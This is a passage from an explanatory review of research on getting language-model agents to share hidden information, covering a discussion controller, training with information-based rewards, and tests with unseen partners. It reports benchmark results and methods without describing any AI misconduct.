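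The comparison with turn-taking also depends on the set-up. Untrained Qwen3-8B groups scored 15% in the turn-taking results that Babu and colleagues used, but 64% on HiddenBench tasks in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The discussion rules therefore seem to make a large difference even without a controller.

The controller can manage agents built on different models. With four different models in a group, the rule-based version reached between 88% and 97%, depending on which model received which facts. But the controller only works if every agent reports its beliefs, speaks when asked and allows trial messages that the group never sees. A shared platform could require this, as the booking site did when it made agents read their messages before checkout. A single builder could still copy the simplest part by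 having its agent ask quiet partners what else they know.

### Training models to collaborate

Chen and colleagues trained three small models to share and request useful facts. In their training task, two to four agents choose among four options, each rated on five attributes, but every agent sees only part of the table. A program calculates the probability each agent should assign to the correct option, given what that agent has seen and heard. An agent earns a reward when its true and properly sourced message raises this probability for the others. For example, raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits of information. Agents also earn rewards for requests, based on the value of a truthful answer, and for using what they have heard.

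All three models then improved on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on. Qwen3-8B rose from 64% to 75% on HiddenBench, but only from 35.5% to 38.8% on Sun and colleagues' suite. Training the model only on whether the team succeeded gave smaller gains overall. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following barely changed, so the models probably improved at collaboration specifically. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) also tried prompting and further training in a task with divided information, but models still had trouble communicating what they knew.

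Chen and colleagues trained each model with copies of itself, then tested it on new tasks, again in teams of copies. As in the lever game, such training could teach habits that only the copies share, although this is less likely with plain-language messages than with private signals. A builder could train its own agent this way without involving anyone else, but these results don't show whether the gains would carry over to work with another company's model.

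Researchers who train game-playing agents have more often tested them with unseen partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained agents in altered versions of a game that block certain situations, which exposed them to many kinds of imperfect partner. The agents then worked well with new partners, including people. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used programs written by coding agents to guide which conventions emerged in self-play, and this method gave their best results with outside bots. These agents learn one game at a time and do not hold conversations, so the results offer a way to test language models more than a ready solution for them. Researchers could test Chen and colleagues' trained models in the same way, by pairing them with models from other developers that had no part in the training.
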